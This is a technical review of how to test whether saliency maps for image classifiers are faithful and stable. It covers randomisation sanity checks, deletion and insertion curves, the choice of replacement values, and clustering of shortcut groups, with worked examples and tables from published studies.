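When a darkened photograph's saliency map moves from the horse to the fence, the model may have changed its evidence, or the saliency method may have produced a misleading map. Write $R(x)$ for the map that a perfectly faithful method would give for image $x$, and $\varepsilon(x)$ for the error in the actual map, so that $E(x)=R(x)+\varepsilon(x)$. Once the tester has undone any movement of the image content, the observed change is

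$$E(g(x))-E(x)=\big[R(g(x))-R(x)\big]+\big[\varepsilon(g(x))-\varepsilon(x)\big].$$

The first bracket is the change in the model's evidence and the second is the change in the method's error. The tester sees only their sum, so the map can stay the same when the evidence changes (false stability) or change when the evidence doesn't (false instability).

Researchers can't observe $R$ directly, so they test saliency methods when they know whether $R$ should change, such as after replacing all of a network's learned parameters with random numbers.

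### Maps that hardly depend on the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two such tests for false stability in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the weight-randomisation test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the resulting maps with the originals. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so its maps should look different. They ran this test on Inception v3, an ImageNet network, and on smaller networks for digits and clothing.

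The label-randomisation test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" trains a network on images with shuffled labels until it gets over 95% of those labels right. The network can do this only by memorising the images, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. If a saliency method gives much the same maps for this network as for one trained on correct labels, the maps don't show what a network has learned about the classes.

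Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided Backprop's maps stayed the same no matter how many layers had random weights. They also still highlighted most of the digit when the network was trained on shuffled labels. Guided Backprop was among the most stable methods in Tetkova and Hansen's comparison.

A bird's outline remained visible in integrated gradients maps after several blocks of the network were given random weights, and the maps' absolute values stayed highly correlated with those from the original network. But the correlation between signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Taking absolute values before clustering can therefore hide the part of the map that depends on the model.

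Some of these maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a model. Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance with a one-layer network that slides a small filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Suppose a row of six pixels has the values 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5, and the filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. The results are 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, so the score is the fourth pixel minus the third. The gradient is −1 at the third pixel, +1 at the fourth and zero elsewhere, so the map marks the edge even though the network has learned nothing.

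Saliency maps that follow edges would form neat clusters even for an untrained network. A source tag is small, sharp lettering in the same corner of many photographs, so these maps would produce a "tag" cluster whether or not the network used the tag. Mild darkening leaves the edges in place, so cluster retention would also be high. Leaving out some photographs and clustering again would not expose the problem, because the clusters do group similar pictures. A simple check is to run an edge detector on the photographs and see whether its output forms the same clusters.

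More recent methods can partly fail the weight test. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied it to a network that detects crop diseases, using 40 pictures of apple leaves. After the researchers randomised the final classifier, the new map's rank correlation with the original was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's correlation was still 0.81 after they also randomised the last feature block, and it fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only after they randomised earlier blocks. Much of a SmoothGrad map in this network therefore came from the structure of the image.

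### Criticism of the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a faithful saliency method can fail the weight test because of the pictures used. When a picture shows a handwritten digit on a black background, the digit is the only thing for a network to respond to. A trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and if they do, a faithful method should give similar maps for both.

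They designed tasks without this problem. In one, each picture showed a digit, sometimes with a rectangle or circle added. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. In the examples they show, Guided Backprop highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and its maps for a random network differed from both. In another task, pictures showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The trained network's maps highlighted only the espresso, while an untrained network's maps highlighted both objects.

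*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* says that failing the weight test doesn't show that a method is insensitive to weights in general. But suppose a horse fills the centre of every photograph in a test. If the maps for a trained network and a random one look alike on those photographs, the tester can't use the maps to study the trained network, even if the method would do better on another task.

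Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the test gives noisy maps good scores. Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity partly with SSIM, which depends on the covariance between two maps. Two maps of random noise have a covariance of about zero, so their SSIM is near zero and they get an almost perfect score, although they contain no information. Plain gradients are noisy, which may explain part of their good result. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights also make a network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, so a map could change for that reason alone.

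Their other objection is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. Suppose two groups of neurons are the same size, but one is ten times as active, and the connections from both have random weights centred on zero. When the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group's equals or exceeds it only about 3% of the time. Image regions that strongly activate the lower layers therefore tend to keep dominating the output, and a faithful map must still show them. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals, so the maps should have changed little, as they did.

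These objections help explain a conflict between tests. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did worse than plain gradients on the randomisation test, but clearly better when Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-ranked regions and measured how far the model's score fell. They still accept that a map should change when the weights do, but recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether the map changes, not to rank methods that pass.

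Whether a saliency method passes the randomisation test can depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a map built into a vision transformer. After full randomisation, the cosine similarity with the original map was 0.963, which looks like a clear failure, but the overlap between the top 10% of patches was 0.109, about what chance would give. Smooth maps without negative values can easily produce this combination. For example, if two 10 × 10 maps have the value 1 everywhere except in ten cells with the value 1.5, and the maps share none of those ten cells, their cosine similarity is still 0.98.

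*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) found a similar conflict for a variant of LRP after randomising the last three layers of VGG-16. The rank correlation stayed at about 1.00, while SSIM fell to between 0.45 and 0.56. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves SSIM out of its randomisation test, citing Binder and colleagues. For clustering, the most relevant measure is the one used to group the maps.

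Passing is also only a minimum requirement, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), maps from several methods depended on the trained weights, but most of the gradient-based maps changed only slightly when the researchers shuffled the image's pixels. A map that barely changes when the image loses all spatial structure could easily look stable under blur.

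### Maps that change when the evidence does not

*The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) describes the classic test for false instability. The researchers trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then subtracted 1 from every pixel. In a second copy of the network, they changed only the first layer's biases, from $b$ to $b-w^{\top}m$, where $w$ contains a neuron's weights and $m$ is the shift. The new biases cancel the shift, so the second network gives the same output for a shifted image as the first gives for the original.

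The plain gradient was identical for both networks, but multiplying it by the input gave different maps. Suppose a white pixel is 1, a black pixel is 0, and both have a weight of 2. Their contributions are 2 and 0. After the shift, the pixels are 0 and −1 and contribute 0 and −2, so the importance moves from the white stroke to the black background. The constant rises by 4, which keeps the score at 2.

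A version of LRP that measures contributions from zero failed for the same reason. Integrated gradients failed with an all-zero baseline but passed with a black one, because the shift changed the value of black along with the rest of the image. The black baseline failed when the shift was a checkerboard pattern instead of a single number. SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method it averaged.

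Pixel scaling and the baseline can affect a saliency map even when the network has been adjusted so that the model behaves identically. An ordinary perturbation, such as darkening a photograph, involves no such adjustment, but both settings should still stay fixed throughout a perturbation test. The meaning of the baseline is also worth checking, since zero often stands for the average colour of the training images instead of black.

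Another kind of false instability can occur without any change to the network. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) cites work by Ghorbani and colleagues, first released in 2017, in which imperceptible changes to an image drastically altered its saliency map without changing the prediction. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues showed that an attacker could steer a map towards a chosen pattern, and attributed this to the curvature of the function the network computes.

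The argument starts from the fact that a gradient map records slopes. For a small alteration $\delta$,

$$\nabla f_c(x+\delta)\approx\nabla f_c(x)+H\delta,$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the score, which measure how quickly the slopes change. If the function is strongly curved, $H\delta$ can be large even when the score hardly moves. Consider a model with two pixels, $u$ and $v$, and the score

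$$f=u+0.01\sin(100v).$$

At $v=0$, both slopes are 1, so the pixels look equally important. Raising $v$ by 0.0157 increases the score by only 0.01, but the slope for $v$ falls to 0, so the second pixel now looks irrelevant. The gradient is correct at both points, but it is a poor measure of what the prediction depends on, because changing $v$ can never change the score by more than 0.02.

An attacker searches for the alteration that changes the map most, whereas blur and darkness are not selected for their effect on the map. These results therefore show how much a map can change, which may be more than it usually does.

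LIME can give different maps for exactly the same image because it hides segments at random. Trying more combinations of segments reduces this variation. Fixing the random seed makes the map repeatable but leaves the sampling error. Perturbations such as blur can also change the segment boundaries, because LIME usually divides the picture by colour and texture. Reusing the clean photograph's segments, moved along with any rotation or shift, avoids this.

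### Smoother maps and the loss of fidelity

SmoothGrad reduces instability in gradients by averaging them over noisy copies of the image. In the two-pixel example, noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma=0.02$ gives an averaged slope for $v$ of about 0.14 at the first point and 0 at the second, so the jump between them shrinks from 1 to about 0.14. But the true slope at the first point is 1, so averaging moves the map further from the gradient it is meant to represent there.

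Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, analyse this trade-off for a different source of instability, the randomness of training. They define the fidelity error as the largest expected distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed maps, and prove that for plain gradients it is at most

$$\Lambda\,\sigma\sqrt{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of input values and $\Lambda$ depends on the size of the network's weights. Their stability error concerns how far a map lies from the average over many training sets, and how much replacing one training image can change that distance. The upper limit for this error shrinks in proportion to $\sigma^{-1/(\beta c+1)}$, where $\beta$ and $c$ describe the training process. If $\beta c=1$, using four times as much noise halves the limit on the stability error and quadruples the limit on the fidelity error.

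The actual errors can be smaller than these upper limits, but experiments on standard image datasets showed the same trade-off. Ye and Farnia suggest putting fidelity first when looking for the cause of a misclassification, and stability first when looking for general patterns in the data. A perturbation test is closer to the first use, so heavy smoothing could remove the change the tester is looking for.

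Fidelity here means closeness to the unsmoothed gradient, which is narrower than faithfulness to the model. The small ripple in $v$ barely affects the score, and a map that smooths it away may better describe the model's behaviour over a wider range. A steadier map can therefore be more or less faithful to the model, and we can't tell which from its steadiness alone.

### A large stability benchmark from 2026

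Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar measured the stability of four saliency methods on four networks and about 70,000 images. They rotated the images by 15 degrees, shifted them by 20 pixels, brightened them by half, added noise and compressed them as JPEGs. They compared maps only when the model's predicted class stayed the same, and averaged three similarity measures into one score. Before averaging, they rescaled the rank correlation to run from 0 to 1. The table converts it back to the usual scale, on which 0 means no relation:

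| Saliency method | SSIM, ImageNet | Rank correlation, ImageNet | Overlap of top 100 values, ImageNet | Combined score, ImageNet | Combined score, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The gap between Grad-CAM and integrated gradients was about twice as large as the biggest difference between networks for any one method. The researchers suggest that Grad-CAM's coarse 7 × 7 grid smooths out small changes before they affect the ranking. Grad-CAM's lead may therefore come partly from the same trade-off as SmoothGrad's.

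The stability of the maps for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, may be misleading. The researchers gave each network a new output layer for COCO's 80 kinds of object but did not train the network on COCO. If the new layer kept its random starting weights, its outputs were meaningless, yet the maps were almost as stable as those for ImageNet.

The comparison between kinds of perturbation is weaker. Combined scores averaged 0.50 for rotations and shifts, 0.56 for brightness and noise, and 0.58 for compression. But the paper doesn't describe rotating or shifting the maps back, so a map that moved correctly with the image would have scored lower. The reported shares of unchanged predictions also conflict. The paper gives an average of 63% for ImageNet, but averaging the highest ImageNet share listed for each perturbation gives only 41%.

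### Accurate models that use different evidence

Two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Suppose a horse's head and legs are always visible together and provide equally strong evidence, so that their strengths $h$ and $l$ are equal in every photograph. Three models with the scores $h$, $l$ and $(h+l)/2$ then behave identically, but a faithful saliency map highlights the head for the first, the legs for the second and both for the third. Accuracy on these photographs can't be used to tell the models apart. Their explanations are non-identifiable, meaning that the models' behaviour doesn't determine them.

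Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, tested whether models with similar behaviour share explanations in practice. They trained models based on six existing networks to predict people's ratings of how authentic 1,367 AI-generated pictures looked. They trained each model ten times, with different random starting weights and data splits.

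The Grad-CAM maps from the ten copies of each network type were similar, with average correlations from 0.78 to 0.99. Maps from different network types generally agreed weakly. For maps made by masking small patches, the correlations between types were near zero, except for 0.35 between the closely related VGG-16 and VGG-19. Some of the models that disagreed were about equally accurate, such as DenseNet161 and Barlow Twins, whose predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.63 and 0.62.

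Copies of a model could agree closely and still use the wrong evidence. The VGG models had some of the most consistent maps (0.99), but they seem to have predicted authenticity by judging image quality. Once the researchers accounted for people's quality ratings, the VGG predictions were almost unrelated to the authenticity ratings (0.01 and 0.03, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for the other networks).

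Agreement within network types is probably higher than it would be if the networks had been fully retrained. Re Depaolini and Hasson kept the original networks fixed and trained only a small addition on top, so all ten copies shared the feature maps that Grad-CAM uses. They also didn't run randomisation tests on their models, so some of the disagreement between network types may come from the saliency methods. The LIME maps are especially uncertain because LIME's linear models accounted for only about 43% to 60% of the variation in the networks' outputs, depending on the network.

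In a reliability test, maps from one network are therefore weak evidence about another, even if the two are equally accurate. Perturbations can help distinguish such models. Covering the horse's head makes $h$ and $l$ differ, and only the models that use the head lose part of their score.

### Five controls and what each rules out

A tester can tell some of the possible causes apart by repeating the whole procedure, including the clustering, under conditions where the expected result is known.

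| Control | What a good result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs on the same image | random sampling as the cause of most movement | errors that recur in every run |
| A randomised network | clusters and retention that come only from the pictures | whether the trained network's maps are correct |
| A second saliency method | a peculiarity of one method | faults that both methods share |
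| Retrained copies of the model | an accident of one training run | shortcuts and map errors common to all copies |
| A model with a planted shortcut | a procedure that misses even a known change | subtler changes |

Running the saliency method repeatedly on the same photographs shows how much its maps vary by chance. In the invented horse example, blur moved 20 of the 60 "animal" maps, or 33%, to another cluster. Suppose that two runs of LIME on the same sharp photographs put 6 of those 60 maps in different clusters. Sampling alone would then move about 10% of the maps, and the blur has added to that. The tester should also repeat the runs on the blurred photographs, because the maps may be noisier there. Grad-CAM normally gives the same map every time, so repeated runs can't reveal its errors, and a barely visible perturbation is more useful.

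The randomised network tests for false stability. If its maps also form a "tag" cluster, with 95% retention under blur, then the trained network's 97% retention in the tag cluster is no evidence that it relies on the tag. Given the findings of Binder and colleagues, it is best to run the test twice, once with all the layers randomised and once with only the top ones. A network trained on shuffled labels is a useful addition because it has learned weights but no valid link between pictures and classes, though it requires a full training run.

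A second saliency method helps most if it works differently from the first. Integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP had similar scores in the 2026 benchmark and both depend on gradients, so agreement between them adds little. Grad-CAM and occlusion are a better pair. Suppose 20 of the 60 photographs have maps that move under Grad-CAM, 18 have maps that move under occlusion, and 15 are in both groups. If the movements were unrelated, only about $20\times18/60=6$ photographs would be in both. Those 15 photographs are the best to investigate first. The disagreement over the other eight doesn't show which method is wrong.

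Retrained copies of a model show whether a result is typical of the architecture and training data. Ye and Farnia cite earlier work in which networks with different starting weights produced distinct maps, so one copy isn't enough to judge a training method. But if the saliency map moves to the fence in the dark for only one copy out of five, the movement may still reflect a real change in that copy. If that copy is the one in use, the results from the other four are no reason to trust it.

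A planted shortcut tests whether the procedure can detect a change that the tester knows has happened. The tasks of Yona and Greenfeld are a good starting point because the tester decides which object determines the label. To make a network switch evidence when the brightness changes, the tester can train it on bright and dark pictures of horses and cows, each with a small square in one of the lower corners. In bright pictures, the animal determines the label and the square's position is random. In dark pictures, the square determines the label (left for "horse", right for "cow") and the animal is random. A network that does well on both must use the animal in bright pictures and the square in dark ones.

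The tester then takes bright pictures of horses with the square on the left and darkens them to the level used in training. The network should still output "horse", so its accuracy won't reflect the change, but the highlighted area in a faithful map must move from the animal to the square. If most of the maps stay in the "animal" cluster, the saliency method or the clustering is missing a real change. Passing this test shows only that the procedure can detect a compact square in a fixed place. It may still miss a colour cast or a texture, just as SpRAy missed the planted colour for the digit 8.

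## Testing whether the highlighted region drives the prediction

A cluster of saliency maps provides only a hypothesis about what the model would output without the highlighted region. The controls in the previous section can make the hypothesis more plausible, but testing it requires changing the region and running the model again. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this when they cut the source tag out of horse photographs.

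The difficulty is that something has to go in the tag's place, and the model responds to the replacement too.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes parts of an image in the order that the saliency map ranks them.

1. Divide the image into patches and rank them by saliency.
2. Replace the top patch, for example with black, and record the probability of the target class.
3. Replace the next patch as well, and continue until none of the image is left.
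4. Plot the probability against the share of the image removed, and compute the area under the curve.

If the map is faithful, the probability should fall early and the area should be small. Insertion starts from a blank or heavily blurred image and restores the patches in the same order, so a faithful map should give a large area. With $n$ patches and $p_k$ for the probability after $k$ steps, the area is

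$$A=\frac1n\Big[\frac{p_0+p_n}{2}+\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}p_k\Big].$$

Suppose a photograph of a horse has four patches:

| Patches changed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion in the map's order | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Deletion in a random order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.625 |
| Insertion in the map's order | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.675 |

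An area of 0.30 is hard to interpret alone, because any small change to some photographs makes the model predict a different class. The comparison with a random order shows that the patches this map highlights affect the prediction more than most.

### Why the output can fall for another reason

The main objection to these curves is that a classifier trained on whole photographs was probably never trained on a horse with black squares over it. Its score for "horse" may therefore fall because the image is unlike its training data, regardless of what the squares cover. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) adds that the network may misclassify the blacked-out pixels as another object.

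They tested 14 saliency methods, an edge detector and maps of random numbers on 15 combinations of network and dataset. In the deletion test, the random maps came last in only two of the 15 combinations, although they should have come last in all of them. Their average area was 0.302, slightly better than Grad-CAM's 0.310. A likely reason is that a random map scatters black pixels over the whole picture and damages everything in it, while a Grad-CAM map blacks out one area at a time.

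Masking a region can also understate its importance. If a horse is blacked out, its outline is still visible, so the output may hardly fall even though the model was using the animal. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) point out in *Inpainting Insights* that LIME has this problem when the shape of a hidden segment reveals its content.

### Four attempts at a fairer test

ROAR (Remove and Retrain) retrains the model so that it can adapt to the masks. The tester masks the highest-ranked pixels in every training image and trains a new network from the same starting point (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*). If the masked pixels were important, the new network should be much less accurate. ROAR requires a full training run for each amount of masking, and it scores a saliency method as a whole, not a single map.

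ROAR is also a poor test of a cluster because it evaluates a retrained network instead of the original. If the original network recognises horses by the head, a network retrained on headless horses may learn to use the legs and do just as well. Its accuracy would then show that the head isn't necessary for the task, but not whether the original network depends on it.

ROAD (Remove and Debias) keeps the original network and fills the removed pixels with noisy averages of their neighbours, which makes the mask harder to detect. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) traces this approach to the finding that fixed-value masks can distort the results. However, a smooth fill may preserve some of the evidence, since averaging over a patch of brown coat, for example, gives more brown.

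Nieradzik and colleagues avoid removing anything. They change every pixel by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, in whichever direction increases the model's error:

$$x^{*}=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\Big(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x}\Big),\qquad \epsilon=\frac{1}{255},$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and pixel values run from 0 to 1. They then undo the changes in the map's order and record how quickly the original probability returns. The altered image looks the same to a person, and the curves are much smoother. The probability held steady or rose at 97% of the steps, compared with 67% for ordinary insertion. The random maps came last and the edge detector second to last in all 15 combinations.

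However, this test favours gradient-based maps. For such small changes, the increase in the loss is approximately

$$\ell(x^{*})-\ell(x)\approx\epsilon\sum_p\left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_p}\right|,$$

so the quickest way to undo it is to start with the pixels that have the largest gradients. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient had the two best average scores, 0.562 and 0.544. Like those maps, the test misses evidence for which the gradient is near zero. It also leaves the source tag fully legible, so it can't show what the model would do without the tag.

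Photorealistic inpainting uses a second network to fill the hidden region with plausible content. Lindl and colleagues added it to LIME, which normally fills each hidden segment with the segment's average colour. They measured realism by comparing the internal activations that real and altered images produce in a classifier. Images filled by a modern inpainting network were more realistic than those filled with average colours (a distance of 6.7 versus 30.5), but images filled by an older inpainting network were less realistic (56.5).

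The modern network could also restore what the mask was meant to remove. In one picture, the mask left thin traces of three rose hips at its edges, and the network redrew the rose hips from them. Widening the mask by a few pixels prevented this, but a wider mask also covers parts of neighbouring regions. An explanation took about 12 seconds instead of 4, and repeated explanations of the same image agreed slightly less (0.85 against 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement). Lindl and colleagues used inpainting to make saliency maps, not deletion curves, but a tester who fills in a fence would face the same problem and should check the filled images.

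### How far results depend on the replacement

Poolpol and colleagues compared replacements on breast MRI scans. Their vision transformer sorted scans into no lesion, benign or malignant, and they ran deletion tests on 116 of them. They replaced patches with an extreme dark value, an extreme bright value or the scan's own minimum. They also tried attention masking, which makes the transformer ignore a patch and so needs no replacement value. These are the areas under the deletion curves, where lower is better:

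| Order of removal | Black | White | Scan's minimum | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM, and gradient attention rollout adds class gradients to attention rollout. With black patches, Grad-CAM beat a random order by only 0.008, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, Grad-CAM beat the random order by 0.176, so someone who tested only with black patches might have concluded that the maps were useless.

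Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled choice, which seems reasonable because it leaves the remaining pixels unchanged. But it works only for transformers, and the study covers one model, which classified only 57% of the test scans correctly.

Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) found in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* that the choice of pixel values used to replace a hidden patch changed which part of the image appeared to matter. Their network marked flooded areas in satellite radar images, where water is dark. They made occlusion maps with five kinds of replacement, including the lowest value in the image, the average value of dry land and a random rearrangement of the patch's pixels.

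Filling patches with the lowest value made dry land look more important than water, because a very dark patch on land resembles water and confuses the network. Rearranging the pixels highlighted the shorelines. Filling patches with the average value of land showed water supporting the prediction in some groups of images and counting against it in others.

Schlegel and Hänsch then deleted regions in the order of each map's ranking, starting with the highest, and measured how well the predicted water still matched the real water on a scale from 0 to 1. For the maps made with the lowest value, the match stayed near 0.8 at first and dropped sharply only after they had removed the top 60% to 95% or so of regions, depending on the group of images. The maps made with the average value of land did much better in one group with a lot of water, where the match fell to about 0.3 within the first 30%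 of regions removed.

In the deletion test, the network labelled regions deleted by adding noise as water, whatever they had contained. The researchers switched to replacing water with the average land value and land with the average water value. This works with two classes, but with a thousand classes there is no obvious replacement for a class such as "horse".

Even with a fixed replacement, a single image is weak evidence. Tomsett and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by treating each image as a judge that ranks several saliency methods. They measured the judges' agreement with

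$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. If these are 0.4 and 0.5, $\alpha$ is only 0.2, so the ranking for one image says little about the next. They found that such scores can be statistically unreliable, that they depend on details such as the replacement colour, and that different scores did not measure the same property. A tester should therefore average over many photographs from a cluster and repeat the test with at least two replacements.

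### From clusters to interventions

The most complete published example of going from clusters to interventions comes from King's College London. It builds on a method called OSCAR. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduced OSCAR to find shortcuts linked to a sensitive attribute such as a patient's sex. OSCAR ranks the regions of each image by saliency and takes each region's median rank across the dataset. It then checks whether the model under test ranks regions like a model trained to predict the attribute. Because OSCAR produces one map per dataset, it can miss a shortcut that affects only some of the images.

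Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, keep a separate result for each image and cluster those. They compare three models:

- the audited model, trained on data in which the label and the attribute usually go together
- a reference model, trained to predict the same label from roughly balanced data
- an attribute model, trained on the same balanced data to predict the attribute

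The researchers used five image collections, each with two labels and a two-valued attribute. The labels were hair colour in faces (with gender as the attribute), fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays (sex), land bird or water bird, tumour in tissue samples (hospital group), and melanoma in skin images (source collection). In the biased training data, 80% to 98% of the images in each class had the same attribute value. They trained a ResNet50 and a vision transformer on each collection.

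For every test image, they make an LRP map from each model, divide it into a 56 × 56 grid and rank the cells. Let $u$, $v$ and $w$ be the ranks from the audited, attribute and reference models. They fit a straight line that predicts $u$ from $w$ and keep the errors, $r_{u|w}$, which are the part of the audited model's ranking that the reference model doesn't explain. Doing the same for the other pairs gives two scores:

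$$\rho_{\text{shortcut}}=\mathrm{corr}(r_{u|w},r_{v|w}),\qquad \rho_{\text{task}}=\mathrm{corr}(r_{u|v},r_{w|v}).$$

The shortcut score is high if the audited model differs from the reference model in the same places as the attribute model does. The task score is high if the audited and reference models agree on something that the attribute model doesn't explain.

A correlation is a sum over cells, so each score can become a map. If $z_{1,i}$ and $z_{2,i}$ are the two errors for cell $i$ on a standard scale and there are $R$ cells,

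$$\rho=\frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{i=1}^{R}z_{1,i}\,z_{2,i}.$$

A cell with errors of 2 and 1.5 contributes 3, and one with errors of 1 and −1 contributes −1, which the researchers set to zero. A cell with errors of −2 and −1.5 also contributes 3, so the maps include cells that are less important than expected in both models. Achara and colleagues warn against reading the maps as showing what the model uses.

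The researchers join each image's shortcut map and task map, rescale the result to sum to 1, and sort the images into eight groups. They do this either with k-means or non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which lets one image belong partly to several groups. In the face images, the shortcut maps concentrated on the lower part of the picture and the task maps on the hair. In the transformer's bird images, the bird covers only 13% of the picture, but it contained 56% to 61% of each group's strongest task cells and under 8% of the strongest shortcut cells.

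### Errors in the high-risk groups

Achara and colleagues also tested whether the groups could be used to find errors. They formed the groups on half of the test images, calculated each group's error rate, and used those rates to rank the other half by risk. The table gives the percentage of errors they found by inspecting the riskiest 20% of images. A random choice would find 20% of the errors. The last column is the closest to ordinary clustering, because it uses only the audited model's own ranked maps, grouped with NMF.

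| Images | Model | k-means groups | NMF groups | Task score, no groups | Groups of the audited model's maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Transformer | 56.9 | 63.5 | 64.8 | 33.7 |
| Faces | ResNet | 55.3 | 59.3 | 63.5 | 57.4 |
| Chest X-rays | Transformer | 45.3 | 57.1 | 60.8 | 32.6 |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet | 34.8 | 40.2 | 43.0 | 30.3 |
| Birds | Transformer | 34.6 | 48.1 | 46.2 | 29.2 |
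| Birds | ResNet | 55.6 | 73.8 | 79.5 | 69.8 |
| Tissue | Transformer | 31.2 | 43.4 | 55.3 | 21.6 |
| Tissue | ResNet | 42.7 | 46.2 | 53.6 | 34.5 |
| Skin | Transformer | 28.6 | 40.2 | 44.2 | 24.6 |
| Skin | ResNet | 30.9 | 31.5 | 34.5 | 26.1 |

The NMF groups found more errors than a random choice in all ten rows, but in nine of them, selecting by low task score found more errors without any clustering. So the groups are more useful for describing errors than for finding them. For example, blond men were rare in the biased training data, and in one group of faces, nine of the ten most typical images were of men, eight showed blond hair and nine were misclassified.

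Grouping the audited model's own maps worked less well, and for the transformer on tissue it was barely better than chance. Much of the information about errors therefore came from the comparison with the other two models. Achara and colleagues did not compare any of these rankings with the model's own confidence. The images in the top 20% also varied between training runs, overlapping by only 26% to 53% for NMF.

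### Masking and suppressing the regions

The researchers next masked an eighth of each image: the cells with the highest shortcut values, those with the highest task values, or a random selection. For this they used a coarser grid of 16 × 16 cells. With each image's masks based on its NMF groups, accuracy changed by these percentage points:

| Images | Model | Shortcut cells masked | Task cells masked | Random cells masked |
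|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Transformer | −0.8 | −12.5 | −1.8 |
| Faces | ResNet | −0.7 | −10.5 | −2.4 |
| Chest X-rays | Transformer | +1.1 | −11.3 | −6.5 |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet | +0.5 | −4.0 | −1.5 |
| Birds | Transformer | +1.1 | −18.5 | −2.6 |
| Birds | ResNet | +1.3 | −26.5 | −8.7 |
| Tissue | Transformer | −3.5 | −5.1 | −3.6 |
| Tissue | ResNet | −4.1 | −6.2 | −5.9 |
| Skin | Transformer | +0.6 | −1.3 | −0.5 |
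| Skin | ResNet | −0.3 | −2.5 | −3.6 |

Masking the task cells lowered accuracy more than random masking in nine of ten cases, which is good evidence that the models use those cells. The evidence about the shortcut cells is weaker. On a balanced test set, a shortcut can help about as many predictions as it harms, so masking it could leave accuracy unchanged even if the model relied on it. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst of the four combinations of label and attribute is a better measure, because removing a shortcut should narrow it. Masking the shortcut cells narrowed this gap in only three of the ten cases, by 3.7 to 7.3 points.

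On a finer grid, with 56 × 56 cells, random masks lowered the ResNet's accuracy on tissue by 24.2 points, while masking task cells lowered it by only 6.0. The random masks presumably cover the picture with many small holes, which no tissue sample has. A fair control region should therefore match the tested region in shape as well as area.

Achara and colleagues also changed the features inside the network. They multiplied the features at location $i$ by

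$$\gamma_i=(1-S_i)(1+T_i),$$

where $S_i$ and $T_i$ run from 0 to 1 and give the strength of the shortcut and the task evidence there, after removing the overlap between the two maps. A location with $S_i=0.5$ and $T_i=0.4$ keeps 70% of its strength.

With maps from the NMF groups, this narrowed the gap in all ten cases, by 0.1 to 12.8 points, and raised accuracy by 0.3 to 3.7 points. The smallest changes were well within the variation between training runs. For the transformers, the average gap narrowed by 7.4 points with group maps, 4.4 with each image's own maps and 2.9 with one map per dataset, which supports using groups.

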